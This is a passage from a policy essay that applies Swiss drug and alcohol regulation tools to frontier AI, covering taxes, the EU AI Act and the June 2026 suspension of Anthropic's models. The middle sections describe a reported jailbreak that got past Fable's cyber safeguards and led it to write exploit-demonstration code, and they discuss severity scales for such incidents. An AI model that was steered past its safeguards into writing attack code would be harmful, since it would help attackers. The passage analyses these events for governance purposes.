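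It is clearer to count all the answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon's net score was 54. Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's latest public version, answered 68 per cent correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got 22 per cent wrong. The rest follows from the formula:

| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or declined | Guessing rate |
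|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a novelist whose editor checks every fact, but hardly for a nurse looking up a dose. I think a label in this form would help a hospital or a software company choose a model, but would help someone using a companion app much less, because they did not choose the model.

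The label would also need a date and a test version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis then replaced the questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Astra's later rate of 59 per cent therefore does not prove that OpenAI's models had become worse. The questions are also harder than most that people ask, and the rate may differ between health and law questions, so a hospital would want the rate for health questions.

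Publishing such figures could help even people who never read them, if developers compete to improve them. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) still gives accuracy twice as much weight as not guessing in its own overall index. But a low hallucination rate has become a selling point. In the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, although Google's own Argon guessed less by Artificial Analysis' figures.

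### Warnings during the conversation

Swiss doctors must explain a proposed treatment to the patient, including its risks, its chances of success and the alternatives. Schneider and colleagues give this as their example of the verbal duty to inform. An online seller may be unable to fulfil that duty because it never meets the buyer.

A chatbot's product is the conversation itself, so it can give warnings as part of the product. If someone asks how many painkillers to take with a cold remedy, the chatbot can point out that both may contain the same drug before the person takes either. It can also ask what else the person is taking. An online pharmacy can only print the warning and hope the customer reads it. Tool 13 therefore suits AI better than it suits online drug sales, provided that a warning on a screen counts as verbal.

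The same model produces both the advice and the warning about it, whereas a pharmacist can correct a doctor's mistake. The model must also detect when a warning is needed, and the guessing rate measures part of that ability. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a right answer in the test, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time, and the user got no warning when it would have been most useful.

A regulator could test whether a model's answers acknowledge uncertainty, instead of checking whether a banner is on the screen. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how models behave, for example by having them respond with questions that help users think a conflict through. Users would ignore warnings if there were too many, so developers would have to find out which ones work. They could show a warning to a random half of the users in a given situation and compare what the two groups do next.

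### Advertising to people who do not use the product

The Swiss commission says risk-sensitive regulation requires a complete ban on advertising that tries to win over non-users to psychoactive products, and it wants advertising to existing users severely restricted. Current Swiss law is less strict and varies by product. Gambling companies may not advertise intrusively or misleadingly, or target minors or people barred from gambling. Many cantons ban alcohol advertising in certain places, such as sports facilities. The law in principle forbids advertising prescription-only medicines.

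A ban on advertising general chatbots to non-users would be hard to justify. Someone who starts using a chatbot to translate letters is probably better off for it, unlike someone who takes up smoking after seeing an advertisement. The rule against misleading advertising would be easy to apply to chatbots, and existing consumer law already covers much of it. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 after alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

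The ban on advertising prescription medicines is a poor fit for models that only vetted customers can use. An attacker who reads about GPT-6 Cyber still has to pass OpenAI's checks, and an advertising ban could keep defenders from hearing about the model and applying.

Companion apps are a comparable case. An advertisement that offers a lonely 14-year-old an artificial girlfriend targets someone who may become dependent, and a state could ban it without limiting anyone's access to a translation tool. The Swiss gambling rule is a better model for this than the commission's general principle because it also protects some existing customers. Companion apps can advertise to existing users by sending messages in the character's voice, perhaps claiming that the character misses them. The commission would restrict such advertising but not ban it, and it may do the most harm to users who are already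 dependent. California's default block on notifications to minors covers part of the problem. A rule modelled on gambling law would also forbid these messages to adults who have locked themselves out of the app.

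## Prices, taxes and limits on the setting of use

Price influences how much of a product people can buy. The Swiss catalogue has four financial tools: the level of taxation (tool 19), the use of tax revenue (tool 20), minimum prices (tool 21) and fixed prices (tool 22). Its last four tools limit consumption by place (tool 23), time (tool 24) or situation (tool 25), or protect other people from it (tool 26). For frontier models, the financial tools are better suited to funding oversight than to keeping attackers out. The consumption tools correspond to rules on deployment context, which can be much stricter for a hiring system than for a homework helper built on the same model.

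### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Under the Scottish Government's *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012*, the Scottish Parliament can set a price below which nobody may sell alcohol. The minimum took effect in May 2018 at 50 pence per unit, a unit being 10 millilitres of pure alcohol:

minimum price in pounds = litres × strength in per cent × 0.50

A three-litre bottle of cider at 7.5 per cent alcohol could therefore cost no less than £11.25. The minimum for an ordinary bottle of wine at 12.5 per cent was £4.69, which did not affect a wine that already sold for £8. The seller keeps the extra income from a minimum price, whereas a tax would have raised money for the state.

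*Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing (MUP) on alcohol-attributable deaths* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compares monthly deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those in England, which had no minimum price. It estimates that over its first 32 months the policy reduced deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4), or 156 a year. The last ten of those months fell in the pandemic, so the researchers adjusted for each country's restrictions. The result for deaths held up in a range of alternative analyses.

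Their other estimates are less certain. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1 per cent, with an interval from an 8.3 per cent fall to a 0.3 per cent rise. Deaths from acute causes such as intoxication may have increased, but there were too few deaths to tell.

Total alcohol sales fell by only 3 per cent, according to Public Health Scotland's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (2023). Deaths probably fell much more than sales because the policy raised the price of cheap, strong drinks, which many heavy drinkers buy. The benefits were greatest in the most deprived areas, but The Independent reported limited evidence that alcoholics on low incomes drank less.

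The Scottish policy works because a unit of alcohol measures the ingredient that causes the harm. AI providers charge by the token (1,000 tokens are about 750 English words), but the number of tokens does not measure how dangerous the output is. A thousand tokens of poetry cost the same as a thousand tokens of working attack code. A minimum price per token would therefore apply equally to harmless and dangerous output, just as a minimum price per litre would apply equally to lemonade and vodka.

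Five Swiss cantons ban flat-rate alcohol offers, in which customers pay once and drink as much as they like. Many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat rate, so another hour with a companion app may cost the user nothing. Charging by the hour might discourage heavy use, but it would also give the company a reason to prolong conversations. Under a flat rate, each extra hour adds to the company's computing costs and brings in no direct revenue. A daily limit would restrict use without rewarding the company for longer sessions.

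Swiss authorities fix the ex-factory price of every medicine on an official list and review each price every three years. A state could likewise fix what hospitals pay for a vetted model, which would widen access instead of restricting it. But three years between reviews would be far too long for AI models, since the price of Anthropic's strongest models more than halved between April and June 2026.

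### Whom higher prices would exclude

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both launched at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. At those prices, reading a 45,000-word report cost about 60 cents, and writing a 1,500-word summary cost another 10 cents. The shared price did not reflect the models' danger, since only Mythos 5 would help with a cyberattack. Mythos Preview's higher price did not reflect greater danger either, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger.

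Usage quotas also depended on capacity. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had enough computing power to include it again. API customers, who pay per token, had full access from the first day. The planned restriction would therefore have affected a student on a monthly plan, but not an attacker willing to pay for the API.

Suppose a regulator made providers charge five times the launch price. The usage figures below are invented, but the costs follow from Anthropic's prices.

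| Buyer | Tokens read and written | Cost at launch price | Cost at five times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one month | 1 million and 0.2 million | $20 | $100 |
| Small software firm, one month | 100 million and 10 million | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Ransom gang, one attack | 40 million and 4 million | $600 | $3,000 |

The student would probably give up, and the firm might have to choose between the model and part of an employee's salary. If the gang has a 10 per cent chance of collecting $500,000, it expects $50,000 from the attack, so another $2,400 would make little difference to it. It may not pay at all, because attackers can use stolen accounts. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software would have to pay, so a high price could hinder defenders more than attackers.

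A higher price deters misuse more when each misuse earns little. A 200-word scam message costs a little over 1 cent to write at Fable's launch price and nearly 7 cents at five times that price. If each message earns the fraudster 2 cents on average, the increase makes the scheme unprofitable. But scam messages don't require a frontier model, so the fraudster could use a cheaper one.

### Proposals to tax AI

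Most proposals for AI taxes are about jobs and public revenue. The US government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. If AI replaces workers, it will shrink one of the government's main sources of income. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from taxes on data centres and chips to taxes on layoffs and inherited wealth.

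Three House Democrats propose a tax on large AI companies in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. The revenue would fund new jobs in fields such as housing and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company that used an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself.

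People in the industry have also discussed taxes on AI use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned a tax of 3 per cent on revenue from model use, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its tokens. Digital Today reported that the investor Mark Cuban proposed less than 50 cents per million tokens, with an exemption for open-source models and models run on people's own devices.

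None of these taxes would deter the ransom gang. The table shows what each would add to its $600 bill if the provider passed on the full cost.

| Tax | Added cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| House bill, at its starting rates | $12 to $18 |
| Amodei, 3% of revenue | $18 |
| Cuban, at most 50 cents per million tokens | $22 |
| Weinberg, 10% of token costs | $60 |
| Swiss tobacco tax rate, 51% of the final price | about $630 |

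Another drawback of Cuban's tax for controlling risk is that it would proportionally raise prices most for the cheapest models, which tend to be the least dangerous. At 50 cents per million tokens, it would add only 1 per cent to the price of Fable's output but double the price of a small model that sells for 50 cents. Switzerland has a similar anomaly, since it taxes the alcohol in spirits but not in ordinary wine.

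Tokens are also awkward to tax because the same sentence produces different numbers of them in different models and languages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) acknowledge this in *Position* but still favour a token tax. They propose that cloud companies check the developers' counts. They would also collect the tax where people use the model, so Switzerland could tax its residents' use of an American model.

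Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a tax on tokens or API use misses most of the computing used to train a model. A tax on electricity would cover training. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a bill before Congress would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which its sponsor expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. But an electricity tax also covers ordinary cloud storage and video streaming unless the law separates them from AI.

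Opponents worry about economic growth. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that supporters of a tax on computing power overlook AI's economic benefits. Leddy also reports a Tax Foundation warning that ending tax breaks for data centres could drive investment abroad. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that a tax is unlikely to both raise a lot of money and slow AI down, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax. A levy meant only to fund oversight largely avoids this problem, because its rate can be low and it doesn't need to change anyone's behaviour.

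#### What a small levy could pay for

Swiss law reserves part of the revenue from psychoactive products for prevention. The cantons receive 10 per cent of the net proceeds of the spirits tax and must spend it on fighting the causes and effects of addiction. For tobacco, the prevention fund's 13 million francs a year equals only about 0.6 per cent of the 2.1 billion francs that tobacco taxes raised in 2020 for old-age and survivors' insurance. Schneider and colleagues want to strengthen the earmarking for prevention.

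Tobacco's prevention levy is about 0.3 per cent of the price of a pack of cigarettes. A levy on AI services at the same rate would make a large difference in AI oversight. If providers sold $100 billion of AI services a year (an invented round number), it would raise $300 million. By comparison, Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at most $10 million in the 2026 budget year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre.

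The money could pay for tests of new models, undercover purchases from resellers and an independent body to vet customers. It could also support open-source maintainers who have to repair flaws that AI finds, and fund research and treatment for people who depend on companion apps. Tobacco companies in the United States set a precedent by paying fees that support the FDA's regulation of their products.

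Faivre and Cen caution that tax revenue does not automatically reach the people harmed. The law has to earmark the revenue, which makes the money harder to move when needs change. An AI law could reserve revenue from the levy for oversight and prevention but let the agency divide it among programmes each year.

### What the EU prohibits and what it calls high-risk

Swiss law restricts drinking and smoking mainly where they endanger others. Drivers may not be drunk, but they may smoke at the wheel if they take due care. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes between uses of AI. It prohibits some, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and allows others, which it calls high-risk, if companies meet certain duties.

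The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and test it, and design it so people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The same model can fall into several categories:

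| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Helping a pupil with algebra | Neither prohibited nor high-risk |
| Deciding which pupils a school admits | High-risk, duties from December 2027 |
| Reading pupils' emotions from their faces | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk, duties from December 2027 |
| Acting as a safety component of a power grid | High-risk, duties from December 2027 |
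| Diagnosing disease as part of a regulated medical device | Usually high-risk, duties from August 2028 |
| Making a fake nude picture of a real person without consent | Prohibited since December 2026 |

For frontier models, classifying each use is more suitable than giving each model one rating, but the category depends mainly on the purpose the developer declares. An app sold as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device, while a general chatbot that thousands of people use as a therapist may not.

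The postponement means that, until December 2027, the Act does not require employers to have a competent person supervise systems that rank job applicants, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early.

### Who can enforce limits on use

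A provider sees the text of a request but often doesn't know the setting in which the answer will be used. A request for the highest safe dose of a sedative may come from a nurse, a novelist or a person in danger. The provider can forbid some uses in its terms, block certain subjects and look for suspicious patterns in stored requests. These controls suit uses that are harmful almost everywhere, such as writing malware for an attack, but not uses that are harmful only in certain settings.

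The deployer knows much more about the setting. A school knows which pupils are taking an exam and could limit its chatbot to giving hints, or turn it off for two hours. That control covers only the school's accounts, so a pupil with a phone could still use another chatbot. The school would also have to collect phones, as it would to stop pupils texting each other the answers.

A clinic could let a model draft medical advice to a patient but require a doctor to approve it before it is sent. The doctor must actually check each draft, because a doctor who has only ten seconds for each will probably accept most of them. The clinic could measure how well doctors check by adding a few deliberate errors to test drafts and counting how many they catch.

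Therapy needs a stricter rule because the conversation is much of the treatment. A 2025 Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but bars AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions. A therapist can therefore use a model to schedule appointments, but a company cannot sell the same model as a substitute for the therapist. The law is easier to enforce against a company that advertises AI therapy than against a general chatbot that a user turns to for help.

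In hiring, the employer can keep the model from rejecting anyone without human review. The employer should also compare success rates across groups of applicants, since a reviewer who sees one application at a time may not notice a pattern. Under the AI Act, an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants takes on the developer's duties for that system.

For critical infrastructure, the safest limit is on what the model can control. A water company might let a model recommend changes in chlorine levels, but require an engineer to approve each change and use a separate controller to block any dose outside a fixed range. The controller would still work if the model were jailbroken or made a mistake. This protects the water better than a contract clause, which only helps decide who pays for any harm afterwards.

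### Protecting people who are not users

Switzerland's law on passive smoking protects people in enclosed public spaces and shared workplaces. Smokers can go outside, where their smoke does less harm to others. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, likewise protects people who did not choose to use the product. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

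A fake nude picture of a classmate harms her wherever someone makes it, so restricting where people can use the application does not help. The EU therefore bans the application itself. An app store can remove it, and the provider of an image model can make the model refuse to undress people in photographs. This may also block a few harmless requests, because the provider cannot easily verify that the person in a picture has consented. Wrongly refusing those requests does little harm compared with undressing people who never agreed.

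Many of the EU's high-risk uses also affect people who did not choose the system, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software or households whose water supply is run by software. The EU's rules for these uses therefore resemble tool 26, the protection of others, more than limits on a person's own consumption.

### Why the commission prefers to restrict supply

The commission wants few limits on consumption because it respects people's freedom to choose and rejects the assumption that bans deter them from using psychoactive products. It also wants regulation to reduce the burden on the police. Controls on shops restrict availability without requiring the state to monitor individual drinkers. The commission would still consider time limits for gambling and gaming.

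The case for restricting supply is even stronger for AI because of privacy. To stop adults from asking a chatbot for medical advice, the state would have to monitor their conversations, including many about illnesses they have told nobody else about. It could instead require the provider to make the chatbot recommend urgent care when someone describes stroke symptoms. Users could still ask anything, and the state could test the chatbot with its own questions instead of reading users' chats.

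A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to see first is exercising power over other people, who may not know that a model is involved. The argument from personal freedom therefore does not apply to the hospital's use, and a state can regulate that use strictly while leaving a patient free to ask the same model about a headache at home.

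## Bans, and the move to uncontrolled models

A ban is setting 6, the strictest, on the Swiss commission's scale, and a state can apply it to a single tool or to the whole product. If it bans only cigarette advertising, the state can still tax cigarettes and shops can still sell them to adults. Schneider and colleagues want that kind of ban for tobacco but object to blanket bans, under which nobody may legally make, sell or use a product, with a few medical and scientific exceptions.

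The commission had already argued in 2022 that the cannabis ban did not reduce use, that the black market was flourishing and that nobody could guarantee users' safety, according to Walder Wyss' *Cannabis shall be controlled and legally accessible, but not promoted* (2022). A ban that people ignore benefits criminals, costs the state tax revenue and leaves buyers without quality control. An inspector can check the alcohol content on a wine label, but a heroin buyer has only the dealer's word for the drug's strength.

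This argument assumes that other people can make the banned product. Thousands of growers can supply cannabis, while only Anthropic has the weights of Claude Fable 5. A government that bans Fable therefore has little reason to fear a black market in it, unless someone steals the weights. It has more reason to worry about what Fable's users will turn to instead.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had tested Fable with the government and received its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

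At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Dawn reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

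Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

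| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, with a new classifier | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners |

The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This order makes sense if the main safeguard is knowing who the users are, but Anthropic had already limited Mythos to vetted partners before the ban.

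### How dangerous the jailbreak was

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The public argument was mostly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

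Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's later tests, which supports the company's view that an attacker would have gained little. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that has published the weights of leading models.

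Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin is less convincing. The company's first statement mentioned only known, minor flaws, but on 30 June it added that Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In a later description of those classifiers, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should refuse. By that list, the jailbreak got Fable to do something it was supposed to refuse, even if other models would have done it too.

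The new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak almost every time, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Those false alarms may be worth accepting if the jailbreak was a sign of a wider weakness, but if it gave attackers nothing new, the classifier burdens honest programmers while doing little for security.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under the export regulations, it can tell a company that certain exports need a licence because they might reach military intelligence services in particular countries. The department regularly sends confidential letters of this type to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*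 calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Both powers concern exports, and answering a prompt is probably not an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations do treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable sees an answer, not the weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology.

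The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from this rule about foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Copying a model from its answers also takes a lot of work, so the same logic should apply.

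Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer containing working attack code might itself be a controlled export. This would justify controlling those answers. To justify banning all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards cannot block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

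There are other doubts about the order. The military intelligence rule covers only a few countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the order amounted to the mandatory approval that the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out.

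Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case therefore produced no ruling on these questions that a developer could rely on if it received a similar letter.

### The settings between a repair and a shutdown

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that the shutdown would have been far smaller if Anthropic had known its users' nationality, because Americans could have kept their access. But nationality is a poor guide to risk. A nationality check would have excluded a hospital in Zurich and admitted an American criminal. Anthropic would also have had to collect proof of nationality from a vast number of people to exclude a few foreign intelligence services, which could probably obtain false documents.

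Restricting cybersecurity requests would have been better. Fable already passed risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic had launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic could have treated cybersecurity the same way until it had trained the new classifier. To be safe, it might have had to block a good deal of ordinary programming too, but translators and tax advisers could have kept using Fable.

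Mythos needed a separate decision, because a way past Fable's safeguards would have given Mythos's users nothing new. Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. If officials worried that some of those users might pass the model's abilities to a foreign government, they could have reviewed the list of partners on 12 June, as they did two weeks later, and suspended access only for the partners they doubted.

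The government could also have put its evidence in writing and set a deadline. The two sides disagree about how seriously Anthropic took the first warning, and a written notice would have shown what the company had to fix and by when. For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish the technical characteristics of the models that concern it, so that developers know which models a control would cover.

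### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences |
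| Breadth: on how many targets and types of attack does it work? | One specific flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work is it to turn the method into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the method? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public |

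If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however well known or easy to use it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix was unlikely to come soon.

The baseline is what attackers can already do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score zero because any scanner can detect it.

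This would have reduced the June dispute largely to one measurement, the capability gain, which was zero according to Anthropic's evidence and near the top according to Sacks's description. Government testers could have measured it roughly as Anthropic did, by giving the same tasks to other models and comparing the results. The comparison would have needed to include tasks that the Amazon researchers had not tried, since weaker models might match Fable on the few flaws in the researchers' tasks but fail on harder ones.

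The scale also has the main weakness of marginal risk, and it comes from companies whose products would be scored on it. A public body could keep the four questions but fix the baseline at a specific date and do the scoring itself.

During the shutdown, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, which proposes that government agencies make a similar assessment. CNAS would also have them consider whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or an agent's extended task. This is useful because an attacker who needs help with 50 steps gains little from a method that fails after the first.

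CNAS lists responses that range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft doesn't assign a government response to each level, but the two proposals could fit together like this:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the finding |
| CJS-1 | Repair the safeguard in the next routine update |
| CJS-2 | Repair it within days, and send requests on that subject to a weaker model until then |
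| CJS-3 | Limit the affected abilities to vetted users until outside testers have checked the repair |
| CJS-4 | Suspend public access, with written reasons and a date for review |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have led to no restriction. Even at CJS-3, the public could have used Fable for everything except cybersecurity, and vetted defenders could have kept Mythos. Officials would also have had to treat similar cases alike. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and no export controls followed. Fable's greater abilities might justify different treatment, but with a published score, the government would have had to explain why.

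### What happened when OxyContin became harder to abuse

If a control makes one product less useful, some people will switch to another. The best-studied example is OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller. People who misused it often crushed the tablets to snort or inject them. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original tablets with ones that were much harder to crush or dissolve. This was a product change like those under tool 3, and patients could still get the drug on prescription.

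Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who had misused OxyContin in the past month fell from 45 per cent in early 2009 to 26 per cent by late 2012, then stayed roughly level. Of the 88 people who had used both the original and the abuse-deterrent version, about a third had found a way to keep snorting or injecting the latter. The reformulation therefore deterred many people, but others got round it, as happens with a model's safeguards.

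Many people who gave up OxyContin turned to heroin. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) finds that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. They climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. The paper estimates that each opioid death the reformulation prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the combined death rate did not fall.

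*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, OxyContin misuse fell further and heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused the drug beforehand. Its estimates imply that the reformulation may explain up to 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths that followed. Heroin dealers could have expanded in the same states at the same time for other reasons, but the sudden change in the month after the reformulation makes that less likely.

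The longer-term results were worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) found that the more exposed states later also had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine. The new customers apparently helped the illegal market grow, and its later products killed people who may never have taken OxyContin.

The share of the original harm that remains after a control is roughly

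remaining harm = share of users who switch × harm from the substitute relative to the original

For OxyContin, the estimates for the first years put this at about 1, so the control prevented no deaths on balance. To take an invented example for AI, if 60 per cent of the attackers whom a provider turns away switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them, 30 per cent of the harm remains. If the open-weight model becomes as useful as the provider's, 60 per cent remains, so the quality of the substitute matters a great deal.

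Heroin was a close substitute for people dependent on opioids, but a weaker model may be no substitute for someone who needs a software flaw that only the strongest model can find. Honest users can switch more easily because most of their work does not require the strongest model. A strict control might therefore move many programmers but few serious attackers to open-weight models. The programmers may do no harm with these models, but they could help the market for them grow by paying hosting companies and improving the software that runs them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that the June ban prompted conversations about open source and national independence in AI, though such conversations are weak evidence that people switched.

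### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In November 2024 it estimated a lag of about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it found an average lag of about three months. The methods differ, so the lag did not necessarily shrink by nine months, and both figures are more than a year old.

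The average lag is a poor guide to any particular danger. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit in the Amazon report just as Fable had, so there was no lag for that task. For the most difficult exploits, which Anthropic reserves for Mythos, the lag may be much longer than average. To check whether a control still works, a regulator should therefore test the best open-weight models, with their safeguards removed, on the specific abilities the control restricts, and repeat the tests whenever a strong new open-weight model appears.

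If Fable's weights had been public during the June episode, the government could have ordered American hosting companies to stop offering the model, but Anthropic could not have shut down or repaired the copies people had already downloaded. Any jailbreak would have kept working on those copies.

Export law is also much weaker for open-weight models. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and Reddie notes that these models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a published model. The government therefore applied its strictest measure so far to a model that its developer could monitor, repair and switch off. A developer that wanted to avoid such an order would have a reason to publish its weights, a step that nobody can reverse.

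### What a few months are worth

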